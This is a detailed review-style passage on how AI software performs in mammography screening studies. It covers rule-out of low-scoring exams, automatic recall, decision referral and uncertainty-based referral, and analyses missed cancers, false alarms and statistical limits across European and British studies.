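Lång and colleagues published their study about a week after the Stockholm team, and avoided the problem of weighting by using consecutive women. The 9,581 women, aged 40 to 74, came from a tomosynthesis trial in Malmö and were examined between 2012 and 2015. They had both tomosynthesis and ordinary mammograms, but the researchers counted only the results of the ordinary mammograms, which two radiologists had each read. The programme had recalled 255 of the women and found cancer in 68, so 187 of the recalls were false alarms.

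The software was Transpara 1.4.0, the version that Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues had tested. Each row of the table shows what would happen if AI closed every exam with the scores listed in that row.

| Scores closed | Exams closed | Cancers missed, out of 68 | False alarms avoided, out of 187 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,004 (10.5%) | 0 | 6 (3.2%) |
| 1–2 | 1,829 (19.1%) | 0 | 10 (5.3%) |
| 1–3 | 2,723 (28.4%) | 2 (2.9%) | 19 (10.2%) |
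| 1–4 | 3,994 (41.7%) | 4 (5.9%) | 35 (18.7%) |
| 1–5 | 5,082 (53.0%) | 7 (10.3%) | 52 (27.8%) |

Freeman and colleagues extended the calculation to scores of 1 to 7. With that cutoff, the AI would have cleared 73% of the exams without a radiologist and missed 11 of the cancers.

Lång and colleagues concluded that one mammogram in five could go unread without any cancers being missed. They considered missing 10% of cancers unacceptable at first sight, but left the question slightly open because three of the seven missed cancers were of a slow-growing type. They had too few interval cancers to analyse, but none appeared in women with scores of 1 or 2.

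Rule-out would have prevented few false alarms. Clearing exams with AI scores of 1 and 2 would have spared about one woman in 1,000 an unnecessary recall, and even clearing more than half the exams would have spared only about five. Swedish radiologists recall few women to begin with. Most of the false alarms also had high AI scores, which suggests that the software and the radiologists flagged the same features. Preventing false alarms is therefore a much weaker reason for rule-out in Malmö than in St. Louis.

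When about a fifth of exams are closed, the Malmö result is consistent with the two tests from 2019, which missed around 1% of cancers. The Stockholm result is the outlier, since Lunit's software missed none of 347 cancers there when it closed 60% of exams, while Transpara in Malmö missed 7 of 68 when it closed 53%. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two studies can't show that one product was better, because the hospitals used mammography machines from different manufacturers and only the Stockholm team excluded cancers found at a first screen.

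The software version may also matter. Transpara had reached version 1.6.0 by the time the Malmö team published, and the team expected newer versions to miss fewer cancers. Freeman and colleagues also reviewed a German study of version 1.6.0, in which scores of 1 to 5 covered 45% of exams and 5 of 114 cancers. The numbers are so small that chance could explain why it missed 4% of cancers instead of 10%, and the newer version also cleared fewer exams.

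### How much zero missed cancers can prove

The zero counts of missed cancers in the Malmö table are its most appealing results and the easiest to misread. Lång and colleagues gave a confidence interval for every other count, but not for these. The Wald interval, a common formula they used elsewhere in the paper, cannot show the uncertainty here because its width is zero when the count is zero.

Suppose that, over the long run, closing exams with scores of 1 and 2 would miss a share m of the cancers that radiologists find. Each cancer then has a 1 − m chance of scoring above 2, and the chance that all 68 do is (1 − m)^68.

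| True share of cancers missed | Chance of missing none out of 68 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 4.3% | 5% |
| 5.3% | 2.5% |

If the software really missed one cancer in 50, a study of this size would still find no missed cancers a quarter of the time. The last two rows give the upper 95% confidence limits on the miss rate, 4.3% for a one-sided interval and 5.3% for a two-sided one. The Malmö data therefore rule out a miss rate of 10% at this threshold, but not one of 4%.

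The upper limit for the 1,829 closed exams is about 1.6 cancers per 1,000, roughly six times the 0.27 limit in the cost example.

A study with more cancers gives a narrower range for the miss rate. In St. Louis, Pedemonte and colleagues' system cleared none of the roughly 95 cancers that radiologists had caught, and the published interval allows for a miss rate of up to 3.8%. For the 347 cancers in Stockholm, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1.1% at the 60% threshold. At the 70% threshold, where the system missed one cancer, the corresponding exact calculation gives an upper limit of 1.6%, well below the 4.3% that the Stockholm team published.

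These limits assume that nobody chose the threshold by looking at the results. Pedemonte and colleagues met this condition by setting theirs on separate exams before the test. In Malmö and Stockholm, the most notable thresholds are the highest ones listed with no missed cancers. Picking them for that reason makes the software look somewhat better than it would on new patients. This matters less in Stockholm, where raising the closure rate by another ten percentage points added only one missed cancer, than in Malmö, where the next step added two out of 68.

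To show with 95% confidence that a fixed threshold misses fewer than 1% of the cancers radiologists find, a study must include about 300 of those cancers, and the threshold must miss none of them. Finding that many at Malmö's detection rate would take about 42,000 screening exams, more than four times as many as Lång and colleagues had.

### Why the Malmö team doubted that exams could go unread

Lång and colleagues expected considerable legal and ethical difficulties whenever AI working alone missed a cancer, even if its results improved. They concluded that automatically discarding low-risk exams might therefore not be possible, and proposed using the AI scores to decide whether an exam gets one reader or two.

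Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, who included Lång, had mentioned the same alternative a year earlier. They thought it might be especially useful for tomosynthesis, which takes longer to read. In Malmö, closing the exams with scores of 1 to 5 would have removed 53% of all readings, while giving each of them a single reader would have removed about 27%. But with a single reader, a radiologist would still have read the exams with the seven cancers that the AI scored low, six of which were clearly visible when specialists reviewed the images. The MASAI trial later tested a version of this approach.

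Pedemonte and colleagues simulated an AI whose decisions were final, but they considered it more realistic to start with software that marks normal exams in the radiologist's worklist and leaves the decision to the radiologist. Dembrower was more confident that software could work as an independent rule-out reader. But Dembrower warned in the thesis that the public may judge a machine's mistake differently from a radiologist's, even if both are equally hard to avoid, and that someone still has to settle who is responsible when the AI fails.

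## Danish and Norwegian simulations on whole screening populations

By 2022, researchers in Denmark and Norway were testing the software on nearly all the mammograms that a regional programme had taken over several years. They knew which women later developed cancer, so they did not need to weight a sample. They also had more than ten times as many screen-detected cancers as the Malmö team. The Danish researchers simulated rule-in as well.

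### Closing and recalling without a radiologist in Copenhagen

Lauritzen and colleagues used the mammograms of 114,421 women screened in Denmark's Capital Region in 2014 and 2015. The software, which was Transpara 1.7.0 according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Copenhagen study confirms AI's value in breast screening* (2022), scored each exam from 0 to 10. In the simulation, AI cleared exams with scores below 5 as normal and recalled women with scores above a much higher threshold, while two radiologists read the rest. The researchers chose the recall threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity in a separate group of women from the same institution.

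They counted 1,118 cancers, of which 791 were screen-detected and 327 were interval cancers.

| | Double reading | AI protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 1,118 | 791 (70.8%) | 779 (69.7%) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 2,107 | 1,578 |
| All women recalled | 2,898 (2.5%) | 2,357 (2.1%) |
| Specificity | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| Exams read by radiologists | 114,421 | 42,836 |

The AI protocol found 12 fewer cancers, avoided 529 false alarms (25.1%) and spared radiologists from reading 62.6% of the exams. Those unread exams include both the ones AI cleared as normal and the ones it sent straight to recall. Since the protocol recalled only 2,357 women in total, AI must have cleared at least 60% of the exams.

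Another 1,473 women developed cancer after the period for counting interval cancers. The specificity figures count them as cancer-free, so if AI recalled one of them because it detected an early sign of her cancer, the simulation recorded a false alarm.

### How automatic recall makes up for closed cancers

The AI protocol could differ from double reading only at the two ends of the scale. It lost the cancers that radiologists had found in exams scoring below 5, and gained interval cancers in women with high scores whom the radiologists had not recalled. Since the net loss was 12, AI must have cleared exams with 12 screen-detected cancers, plus one more for every interval cancer it gained.

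AuntMinnieEurope shows an example of each, and the two cases offset each other in the sensitivity figure. Radiologists had cleared a 61-year-old woman who was later diagnosed with an interval cancer. The AI gave her mammogram a score of 9.99 and marked suspicious calcifications, so the protocol would have recalled her. In the other case, radiologists found a mass with spiky edges in a 56-year-old woman. The AI marked nothing on her mammogram and scored it 3.73, so the protocol would have given her a normal result.

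Software and radiologists miss different cancers. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, ran Lunit's software on 249,402 exams from the Region of Southern Denmark. They set it to the same specificity as the first of the two radiologists, 97.7%. The software flagged 1,156 of the 1,475 screen-detected cancers, fewer than the first reader's 1,252. But it flagged 117 of the 558 interval cancers, while the first reader flagged 39.

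Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, then simulated rule-out plus rule-in on the same exams. On Lunit's scale from 0% to 100%, AI cleared exams scoring below 3.36% and recalled women scoring about 95.3% or higher. Radiologists read the half of exams that scored in between. The recall rate stayed the same as with double reading, and sensitivity rose from 74.0% to 75.3%, a net gain of 27 detected cancers. As in Copenhagen, the protocol missed some screen-detected cancers but caught some interval cancers. This is weaker evidence than the Copenhagen result because Elhakim and colleagues chose both thresholds using the same exams they tested them on.

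Both simulations assume that if a woman with cancer is recalled, the cancer will be found. Nobody recalled these women because of their AI scores, and further tests can miss a cancer that is diagnosed later. In a Norwegian archive of 122,969 exams, 21 of the 205 interval cancers were in women whom the programme had recalled and then cleared, according to *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation of 122 969 Mammography Examinations*.

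In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tested version 2.8 of Vara's software on a much larger Norwegian archive of exams from ten centres. The most suspicious 1% of exams included 147 of the 1,812 interval cancers. Sending all of that 1% to consensus would have raised the consensus rate from 8.8% to 9.2%, adding roughly 4,000 exams that neither radiologist had flagged. Of these, 96, or about one in 40, belonged to women who later had an interval cancer. Among the women whom the programme actually recalled, almost one in five had cancer. Automatic recall can therefore find additional cancers, but with many more false alarms for each one. In Copenhagen, AI avoided more false alarms by closing exams than it added.

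Rule-in also works only for the very highest scores. Larsen and colleagues simulated an AI that made every recall decision and recalled as many women as the Norwegian radiologists had. It found 555 of the 752 screen-detected cancers, missing 197, and flagged only 44 interval cancers.

### What the noninferiority test established

A noninferiority test starts by assuming that the new method is worse than the old one by at least a fixed margin. Researchers reject this assumption if the data would be very unlikely under it. Lauritzen and colleagues tested sensitivity this way and got a P value of 0.02.

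If the test was one-sided and treated the two sensitivities as independent, that P value corresponds to a margin of about 5 percentage points, given 1,118 cancers and an observed loss of 1.1 points. A 5-point loss would be 56 cancers, or about one for every 2,000 women screened. The test is therefore good evidence against a loss that large, but it does not show that the protocol finds as many cancers as two radiologists do. The result would also be compatible with a true loss of 30 cancers, rather than the 12 observed.

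The result also doesn't show that closing exams is safe on its own, because the test covers the whole protocol, including the interval cancers credited to automatic recall. A programme that closed the same exams but left all recalls to radiologists would lose the same screen-detected cancers without gaining those interval cancers, so its sensitivity would be lower than 69.7%. Programmes that want rule-out alone, perhaps because they don't want to let software recall women, can't rely on this result.

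The sensitivities were also similar partly because the researchers chose the recall threshold to make them so. A lower threshold would have found more interval cancers and caused more false alarms. The more informative finding is that the protocol came close to the radiologists' sensitivity with a quarter fewer false alarms and well under half the reading.

Lauritzen and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the four standard categories of breast density, since dense tissue can hide a tumour. Specificity rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in every category. Sensitivity was also similar across the categories, but the results for individual categories were not statistically significant, so sensitivity could have fallen more in one of them.

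### One radiologist still reads the low scores

*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Capital Region introduced AI in November 2021. One senior radiologist read each exam that the AI scored 5 or lower, a limit the region raised to 7 in May 2022. Two radiologists read each of the others with help from the AI. The region did not close exams or recall women automatically.

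The number of readings fell by 33.5%, which means that about two thirds of exams had a single reader. The recall rate fell from 3.09% before the change to 2.46% after it, and the cancer detection rate rose from 0.70% to 0.82%. But the median time since a woman's previous screen also grew by about 18%, from 845 to 993 days, which is close to the relative increase in detection. Cancers had longer to develop between screens, which could explain much of the rise in detection.

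Like those of the MASAI trial, these results provide little evidence about closing exams without a radiologist. The Norwegian simulation suggests how much that single reader matters. Larsen and colleagues found that closing exams with scores of 1 to 5 would miss 17 screen-detected cancers, compared with 5 if one radiologist read those exams. Keeping that reader would also halve the reduction in readings, from 50% to 25%.

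### The price of each further step in Norway

Larsen and colleagues compared 11 ways of combining Transpara 1.7.0 with radiologists, using the 122,969 Norwegian exams. In three of these combinations, AI cleared the low-scoring exams and two radiologists read the rest. The screening programme had found cancer in 0.61% of exams and recalled 3.2% of women. Clearing exams scored 1 to 5 would have lowered detection to 0.60% and recall to 2.6%. Clearing exams scored 1 to 9 would have lowered them to 0.53% and 1.2%, and left radiologists with a tenth of the exams.

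Based on the exact counts in *Artificial Intelligence Evaluation of 122 969 Mammography Examinations*, closing the lower 50,000 of every 100,000 exams would lose one cancer for every 3,560 exams closed, and closing the next 40,000 would lose one for every 610. The rounded percentages give 10 cancers lost in the first step, or one for every 5,000 exams, and another 70 in the second, or one for about every 570. They make the first step look considerably safer than it was, because a difference of 0.01 percentage points between two rounded figures is too crude for this calculation.

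The counts also make it possible to split the second step in two. Each row of the table covers only the exams that its step adds.

| Scores added | Exams closed | Screen-detected cancers lost | Exams closed per cancer lost | False recalls avoided per cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60,472 | 17 | 3,560 | 40 |
| 6–7 | 23,398 | 16 | 1,460 | 39 |
| 8–9 | 26,716 | 66 | 405 | 16 |

Across all three steps, there is an average of one cancer for every 1,120 exams closed. The rate among exams with scores of 8 and 9 is almost three times as high.

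The earlier example, which counted a missed cancer as 111 false recalls and two radiologists' reading time for one exam as 0.02 of a false recall, can be applied to these steps. Closing exams with scores of 1 to 5 would save reading time and false alarms equivalent to 1,887 false recalls, which exactly equals the harm from the 17 missed cancers. Adding scores of 6 and 7 would save the equivalent of 1,089 false recalls, but the additional missed cancers would count as 1,776. Adding scores of 8 and 9 would save about 1,590, but the additional missed cancers would count as 7,326. The weights are rough, so the tie for scores of 1 to 5 shows only that the decision is close. For scores of 8 and 9, the harm would exceed the savings even if a missed cancer counted for only a quarter as much.

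A more cautious threshold would not remove the risk entirely. Five of the 17 cancers had a score of 1, the lowest possible, and none had a score of 2 or 3. Only one of the two radiologists had flagged each of those five, so they may have been hard to see. Clearing exams with scores of 1 to 3 would have missed these five cancers among 35,201 exams. That rate is low enough to be consistent with the Malmö results, where none of the 68 cancers had a score below 3.

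The same version of the software, at practically the same threshold, also closed 49% of exams in Norway and at least 60% in Copenhagen. The Norwegian scores are finer scores rounded up, so closing scores of 1 to 5 there is practically the same as closing everything below 5 in Copenhagen.

#### Where the remaining readers matter most

Two of the other Norwegian scenarios found almost the same number of cancers with very different workloads. One closed exams scoring 1 to 5 and gave every other exam one reader. It found 651 cancers and cut readings by 75%. The other closed exams scoring 1 to 9 and gave the most suspicious tenth two readers. It found 653 cancers and cut readings by 90%. A second reader for the highest-scoring exams therefore added about as many cancers as a first reader for the four tenths below them. Neither scenario looks acceptable as it stands, since both miss about 100 of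 the 752 cancers.

In a more hopeful estimate, Larsen and colleagues write that detection could reach 0.63%, higher than under double reading, if the AI closed exams with scores of 1 to 5. This figure includes 45 interval cancers in women whose exams had already gone to consensus, where radiologists either dismissed the findings or recalled the women for tests that found nothing. To detect these cancers, radiologists would have to make better decisions with the AI's help, which they could do even if it closed no exams.

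Closing exams would save Norwegian radiologists time on consensus and recalls as well as reading, because fewer exams would go to consensus and fewer women would be recalled. Screen-reading took 6.5 person-years in 2024, and Hovda, Holen and Hofvind estimated another 2.9 for consensus and 6.2 for recalls. If closing exams with scores of 1 to 5 reduced each task by as much as in the simulation, it would save about 5 person-years, or about 7% of the work of radiologists at the breast centres. Reading would account for 3.2 of those person-years. The true saving on reading is probably smaller, because the exams that AI closes are likely to be the quickest to read.

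### Newer software and a million exams

The million exams that Hovda and colleagues used included 5,977 screen-detected cancers, which is enough to measure even low miss rates fairly precisely.

| Lowest scores closed | Screen-detected cancers lost, out of 5,977 | Exams closed per cancer lost in the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 24,200 |
| 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 2,400 |
| 80% | 200 (3.3%) | 1,100 |
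| 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 460 |

Closing half the exams missed far fewer cancers than in the study by Larsen and colleagues, where the lower-scoring half contained 2.3% of the cancers. Beyond that point, the number of missed cancers rose steeply with this product too. When 70% of exams were closed, sensitivity fell from 76.7% to 75.3%, counting all interval cancers as missed.

The closure rates in the table are exact because Hovda and colleagues set the threshold after ranking the exams. A screening programme has to set its threshold before it sees the exams, and the AI may also rank exams less accurately on the programme's equipment. For all cancers, the area under the ROC curve was 0.927 on Siemens machines, which had taken all the images in the earlier Norwegian study, compared with 0.900 on Philips and 0.895 on GE machines.

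Updating a product can make as much difference as switching to another one. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 exams in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The exams came from the two centres in the 2022 study and included 737 screen-detected cancers.

| Scores closed | Version 1.7: exams closed | Version 1.7: cancers lost | Version 2.1: exams closed | Version 2.1: cancers lost |
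|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 49% | 17 | 48% | 4 |
| 1–7 | 68% | 32 | 68% | 10 |
| 1–9 | 90% | 95 | 89% | 48 |

The newer version missed fewer cancers when it cleared two thirds of the exams than the older one did when it cleared half. The 2022 study's figures for cancers missed per additional exam cleared are therefore out of date for this product, but the rate still rises at higher scores. With version 2.1, clearing exams scored 1 to 5 missed one cancer per 14,000 exams, and also clearing those scored 6 to 9 missed one per 1,100 additional exams.

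After the update, eleven screen-detected cancers dropped from a score of 10 to a lower one, including three that both radiologists had considered at least moderately suspicious. Overall, the new version was better at recognising the cancers that radiologists find, which makes it safer to clear exams without a radiologist. But automatic recall depends on recognising cancers that radiologists miss, and there was no sign of progress on that. The number of interval cancers with a score of 10 barely changed, from 90 to 89.

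In 2026, Moshina and colleagues extended the Norwegian work to tomosynthesis, in which a computer reconstructs the breast as a stack of thin slices. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, a commentary by Yao and Chae (2026), summarises the study. It covered 30,724 past exams, and only those that AI rated as high-risk would go to a radiologist. This would cut the reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the screen-detected cancers. The design must include rule-out, although Yao and Chae describe the radiologist's part as a "second read". Giving every exam one reader instead of two would save only 50% of the reading, so to save 70%, AI would have to clear at least 40% of the exams without a radiologist.

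Moshina and colleagues also tested whether the software ranked exams better when it could compare them with the woman's earlier exams, and found no significant difference. The area under the curve was 0.93 for screen-detected and interval cancers together, about the same as for ordinary mammograms in the other recent Norwegian studies.

Because tomosynthesis takes longer to read, each exam the AI closes would save more time. But the estimate of missed cancers is much less certain than the one from the million mammograms. At Norway's usual detection rate, 30,724 exams would include about 190 screen-detected cancers, and 2.7% of those is about five. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

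## Decision referral: AI decides the confident cases and passes on the rest

Leibig and colleagues tested decision referral on one radiologist at a time, whereas the Danish simulations compared their protocols with two radiologists. In Leibig's simulation, the software performed worse than the average radiologist, but the two together performed better than the radiologist alone. Later studies kept this division of labour but changed the rule for which exams go to a radiologist.

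### The German simulation, step by step

Leibig and colleagues collected 1,193,197 exams from 453,104 women at eight German screening sites. They split the women from six of the sites at random, using 70% to train the software, 15% to set its thresholds and 15% as an internal test. The other two sites supplied an external test with 2,793 screen-detected cancers and 80,058 normal exams. The software was developed without images from those two sites, so the external results are a better guide to how it would perform at a new site.

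Cancers made up 3.4% of the external test exams, several times their share in screening. That alone would not distort sensitivity or specificity, but the archive also had too many normal exams that had gone to a consensus conference. These exams are hard to read and would have made every specificity estimate too low, so the researchers weighted each type of exam by its share in the German programme.

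The researchers set the lower threshold so that 97% of the cancers in the threshold-setting group scored above it, and the upper threshold so that 98% of the normal exams scored below it. The software's decision was final for exams that scored below the lower threshold or above the upper one, with its positive decisions applied through the safety net. The radiologist's original decision stood for exams in between. For comparison, they also had the software read every exam alone, using a single cutoff chosen to match the radiologists' sensitivity.

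The table shows the external results.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

With decision referral, the software cleared 63.0% of the normal exams. On the internal test it cleared 60.7%, and decision referral exceeded the radiologist's sensitivity by 4.0 percentage points and specificity by 0.5 points.

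### Where the software's mistakes went

The software working alone missed 154 of every 1,000 cancers in the external test. If the lower threshold worked as well at the new sites as in the threshold-setting group, only about 30 of those 154 scored below it. The other 124 or so scored between the lower threshold and the single cutoff, so decision referral would send those exams to a radiologist.

False alarms follow the same pattern. Out of every 1,000 women without cancer, the radiologist alone flagged 66. The software alone flagged 87, but only about 20 would have scored above the upper threshold. Decision referral flagged 57, of which about 20 came from the safety net and 37 from the radiologist. That was 29 fewer than the radiologist flagged alone, but the radiologist now read only about 350 of the 1,000 normal exams.

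The software can be less accurate than radiologists overall but more accurate on the exams it decides. In support of this, Leibig and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.982 on the confident exams, compared with 0.951 on all exams. Much of that increase comes from the selection, because leaving out exams with mid-range scores removes the ones that are hardest to tell apart, which would improve the results of almost any reasonably good software.

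The results for the whole test set are better evidence. Decision referral and the radiologist differ only on the exams the software decided, so any improvement in both sensitivity and specificity must have come from those exams. The improvement also doesn't depend on one lucky pair of thresholds, since seven of the 16 pairs in the paper significantly improved both measures on the external data.

### The safety net pays for the cleared exams

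The 2.6-point gain in sensitivity is the gain at the high end minus a smaller loss at the low end. In the next table, only the lower threshold changes.

| Cancers meant to score above the lower threshold | Normal exams cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 97% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |

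Each step clears roughly another tenth of the normal exams. The first step lowers sensitivity by 0.3 percentage points, the second by another 0.9 and the third by another 1.5, so the loss grows with each step, much as it did in the Scandinavian archives.

Sensitivity falls by 1.2 points from the first row to the third, and clearing the first 44.5% presumably missed some cancers too. At the setting Leibig and colleagues preferred, clearing exams therefore lowered sensitivity by at least 1.2 points, and the safety net must have raised it by at least 3.8. Without the safety net, the radiologist's sensitivity would have fallen from 87.2% to 86.0% or less. As in Copenhagen, the result doesn't support rule-out alone.

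The safety net also finds fewer extra cancers per false alarm as it widens. Suppose 600 of 100,000 women have cancer and the software clears the same 63% of normal exams. Lowering the upper threshold so that 98% of normal exams score below it, instead of 99%, finds about 8 more cancers and adds roughly 700 false alarms. Lowering it from 97% to 95% finds about 9 more cancers but adds nearly 1,600 false alarms. These false alarms go to the consensus conference, which dismisses many of them, so each one is less serious than an unnecessary recall.

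On the external data, sensitivity rose by 4.4 points for cancers that appeared as calcifications and by 1.9 points for masses. It rose by 4.9 points for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules and by 2.5 points for invasive ones. Sensitivity did not fall significantly in any subgroup the researchers examined.

### From one radiologist to a whole programme

Double reading by definition finds every cancer in this archive, whereas a single radiologist with decision referral found 89.8%. A programme that replaced both readers with one radiologist and the AI would therefore have missed about a tenth of these cancers.

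Leibig and colleagues suggest that both radiologists could use the system, which would save more reading than replacing one of them with AI. The software would then close the low-scoring exams without any radiologist reading them. In the simulation, such a programme could only lose cancers, because the data included no cancers missed by both radiologists that the safety net could catch. If the lower threshold kept 97% of the cancers, the programme would lose the other 3%.

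In a programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that is about 0.29 lost cancers per 1,000 closed exams, slightly above the limit of 0.27 in the earlier cost example. The software has since improved. A later version lost 1.8% of the cancers when it closed 70% of the million Norwegian exams, though it had the advantage that its threshold was set afterwards.

To show a benefit for the whole programme, a study must include cancers that both readers missed. An abstract by Bunk, Byng and colleagues on Vara's website describes a simulation that did. The programme's sensitivity was 59.7% without AI and rose by 3.9 points with decision referral, while the software cleared 50.7% of exams for each radiologist. The figure without AI is far below Norway's 78.6%, probably because the simulation counted more of the cancers diagnosed later as misses. The result suggests that, across a programme, the safety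 net can make up for cancers missed in the exams the software clears, but an abstract on a vendor's website is weak evidence.

#### When the radiologist ignores the alert

The simulation treated every confident call as final, so it left out how radiologists would respond to prefilled reports and alerts. Leibig and colleagues point out that radiologists who correct the software's errors would improve on these results. Dismissing correct alerts would make the results worse, and the study can't show how often radiologists would do that.

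In the published figures, clearing exams lowered sensitivity by between 1.2 and about 3 points, so the safety net must have raised it by between 3.8 and 5.6 points. The overall gain would disappear if radiologists dismissed somewhere between half and two thirds of the correct alerts. Eisemann and colleagues later studied radiologists using the system in practice.

Vara had a direct interest in the result. It funded the study, employed four of the six authors and helped to collect and analyse the data. The other two authors controlled the data submitted for publication. The company keeps the software private, but it has published the evaluation code and the data behind the figures, so outsiders can check the calculations but not the selection of exams.

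### Referral by measured uncertainty in the Netherlands

Verboom's team compared its design directly with double reading, using 41,469 exams from one Dutch screening unit in Utrecht, with 332 screen-detected and 34 interval cancers. According to RSNA, the team chose the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification*, had already compared two ways of measuring uncertainty. In both, a commercial program first marks suspicious regions, and a second network then estimates several times how likely each region is to be malignant. On each run the network randomly skips some of its layers, so the estimates differ. One measure is how widely they vary. The other starts from their average, m, and calculates its entropy:

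**H = −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)**

Entropy is 1 when m is 0.5, about 0.47 when m is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.08 when m is 0.01 or 0.99. The network classified regions well when they were more certain by either measure. At the same specificity as double reading, its sensitivity was 92.1% for all regions, 96.9% for the half that were more certain by the first measure, and 97.1% for the half that were more certain by the second.

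According to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, the team in the 2025 study tried eight measures of uncertainty and got the best result from the entropy of the most suspicious region. Two radiologists read the exams above an entropy limit, and the software decided the rest using each exam's overall score.

| | Double reading | Hybrid design |
|---|---|---|
| Exams read by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% |
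| Recalls per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |

To find about as many cancers as double reading, the software alone would have had to recall 52.8 women per 1,000, more than twice as many. Verboom said in The American Journal of Managed Care's *Uncertainty Metrics in AI-Assisted Mammograms Screenings* (2025) that the team's experimental model is weaker than the best available ones. A better model might therefore be able to decide more exams.

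#### How many women AI would recall on its own

Verboom explained that the 19% figure from this study is the share of all recalls that AI would make without a radiologist. RSNA's press release instead states that AI would make the decision to recall "19% of women", and the interviewer for The American Journal of Managed Care took the figure to mean 19% more recalls.

Of every 1,000 exams, AI would decide 381. It would recall about 4.5 of those women, or about 1.2%, and close the other 98.8% of the exams it decided. It would therefore close just under 38% of all exams.

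Verboom suggested that a radiologist could review these few recalls, since it is hard to explain to a woman why she has been recalled if no person made the decision. This would raise the share of exams that radiologists read only slightly, from 61.9% to about 62.4%. But Verboom also noted that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and AI would still close the exams of roughly 376 women per 1,000 without a radiologist reading them.

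#### Whether entropy adds anything to the score

The winning measure, entropy, depends only on m, the average of the repeated estimates, and not on how much they disagreed. Limiting entropy is therefore equivalent to setting two cutoffs on m, one near 0 and one near 1. The same is true of Raghu and colleagues' simpler formula. If the exam's overall score rises and falls with m, the design is very close to the one Leibig and colleagues used.

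The team's published examples fit this reading. Three exams with scores of 30, 40 and 44 had entropies of 0.57, 0.86 and 0.98, rising towards the middle of the scale. Working alone with a single recall threshold, the software would have dismissed the cancers at 40 and 44. A second, lower threshold on the score would also have sent both to radiologists. The exam with an entropy of 0.57 was the missed cancer described earlier, which counted as certain. By the formula, its m was about 0.13, so an exam could count as certain even when there was considerable room for doubt.

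The team also compared its design with one that ignored uncertainty and sent the highest-scoring exams to radiologists. Radiologists would have had to read 91.1% of exams under this alternative to keep detection and recall similar to double reading. This result is weaker evidence for measuring uncertainty than it seems, because the alternative had only one threshold. It could clear exams but not recall anyone, so it could not offset a missed cancer by finding another. A comparison with two thresholds on the same score would have been a fairer test of what entropy adds.

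#### What the radiologists are left with

Cancer was about as common among the certain exams (9.8 per 1,000) as among the uncertain ones (8.6 per 1,000). The certain group includes exams that the software rated as suspicious with confidence, so it is not a low-risk group. Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain exams. Those exams came more often from younger women with dense breasts, so AI would decide alone less often for these women.

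On the exams rated certain, sensitivity was 85.4% for the software and 88.9% for double reading. The difference was not statistically significant, but these exams included only about 75 cancers, too few to show that the two are equally sensitive. The uncertainty measure also covers only the network that classifies regions. If the program that marks regions misses a tumour, the other regions may all look harmless and the exam can count as a certain normal.

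All the images came from one unit and one manufacturer's machines. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that the team plans to study the design prospectively in 84,000 Dutch women.

### Learning from radiologists' past decisions

A system can also choose which exams to refer to radiologists by comparing the software's past accuracy with theirs. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents one such system, CoDoC, which Google developed and described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC works with any existing AI product without access to its inner workings. For each past exam, it needs only the AI score, the clinicians' decision and whether the woman turned out to have cancer.

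Suppose the AI would call an exam normal. For exams with that score, let a be the share of all women with cancer who had the score and whom the clinicians flagged. Let b be the same share among women without cancer. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. The system passes the exam to the clinicians when:

**λa > (1 − λ)b**

The left side is the value of the cancers the clinicians would catch, and the right side is the harm of the false alarms they would raise. This is the earlier cost rule for closing exams, except that it leaves out the cost of reading. If the AI would call the exam suspicious, the system instead passes it on when the false alarms the clinicians would prevent outweigh the cancers they would dismiss.

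Estimating these shares is hard because cancers are rare. The British data used to fit the rule included only 243 of them, spread across the whole range of scores. With so few, many different pairs of thresholds fit the past exams equally well but may perform differently on new ones. Dvijotham and colleagues smooth the data, so that each exam also counts a little towards nearby scores. With plenty of data, as in Britain, smoothing gave nearly the same results as Leibig and colleagues' method of trying thresholds. Smoothing did better only on a small American archive.

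#### Results against British double reading

The British test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months of the mammogram. It therefore included cancers that both readers had missed. The test compared the system with the final decision after double reading.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
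| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

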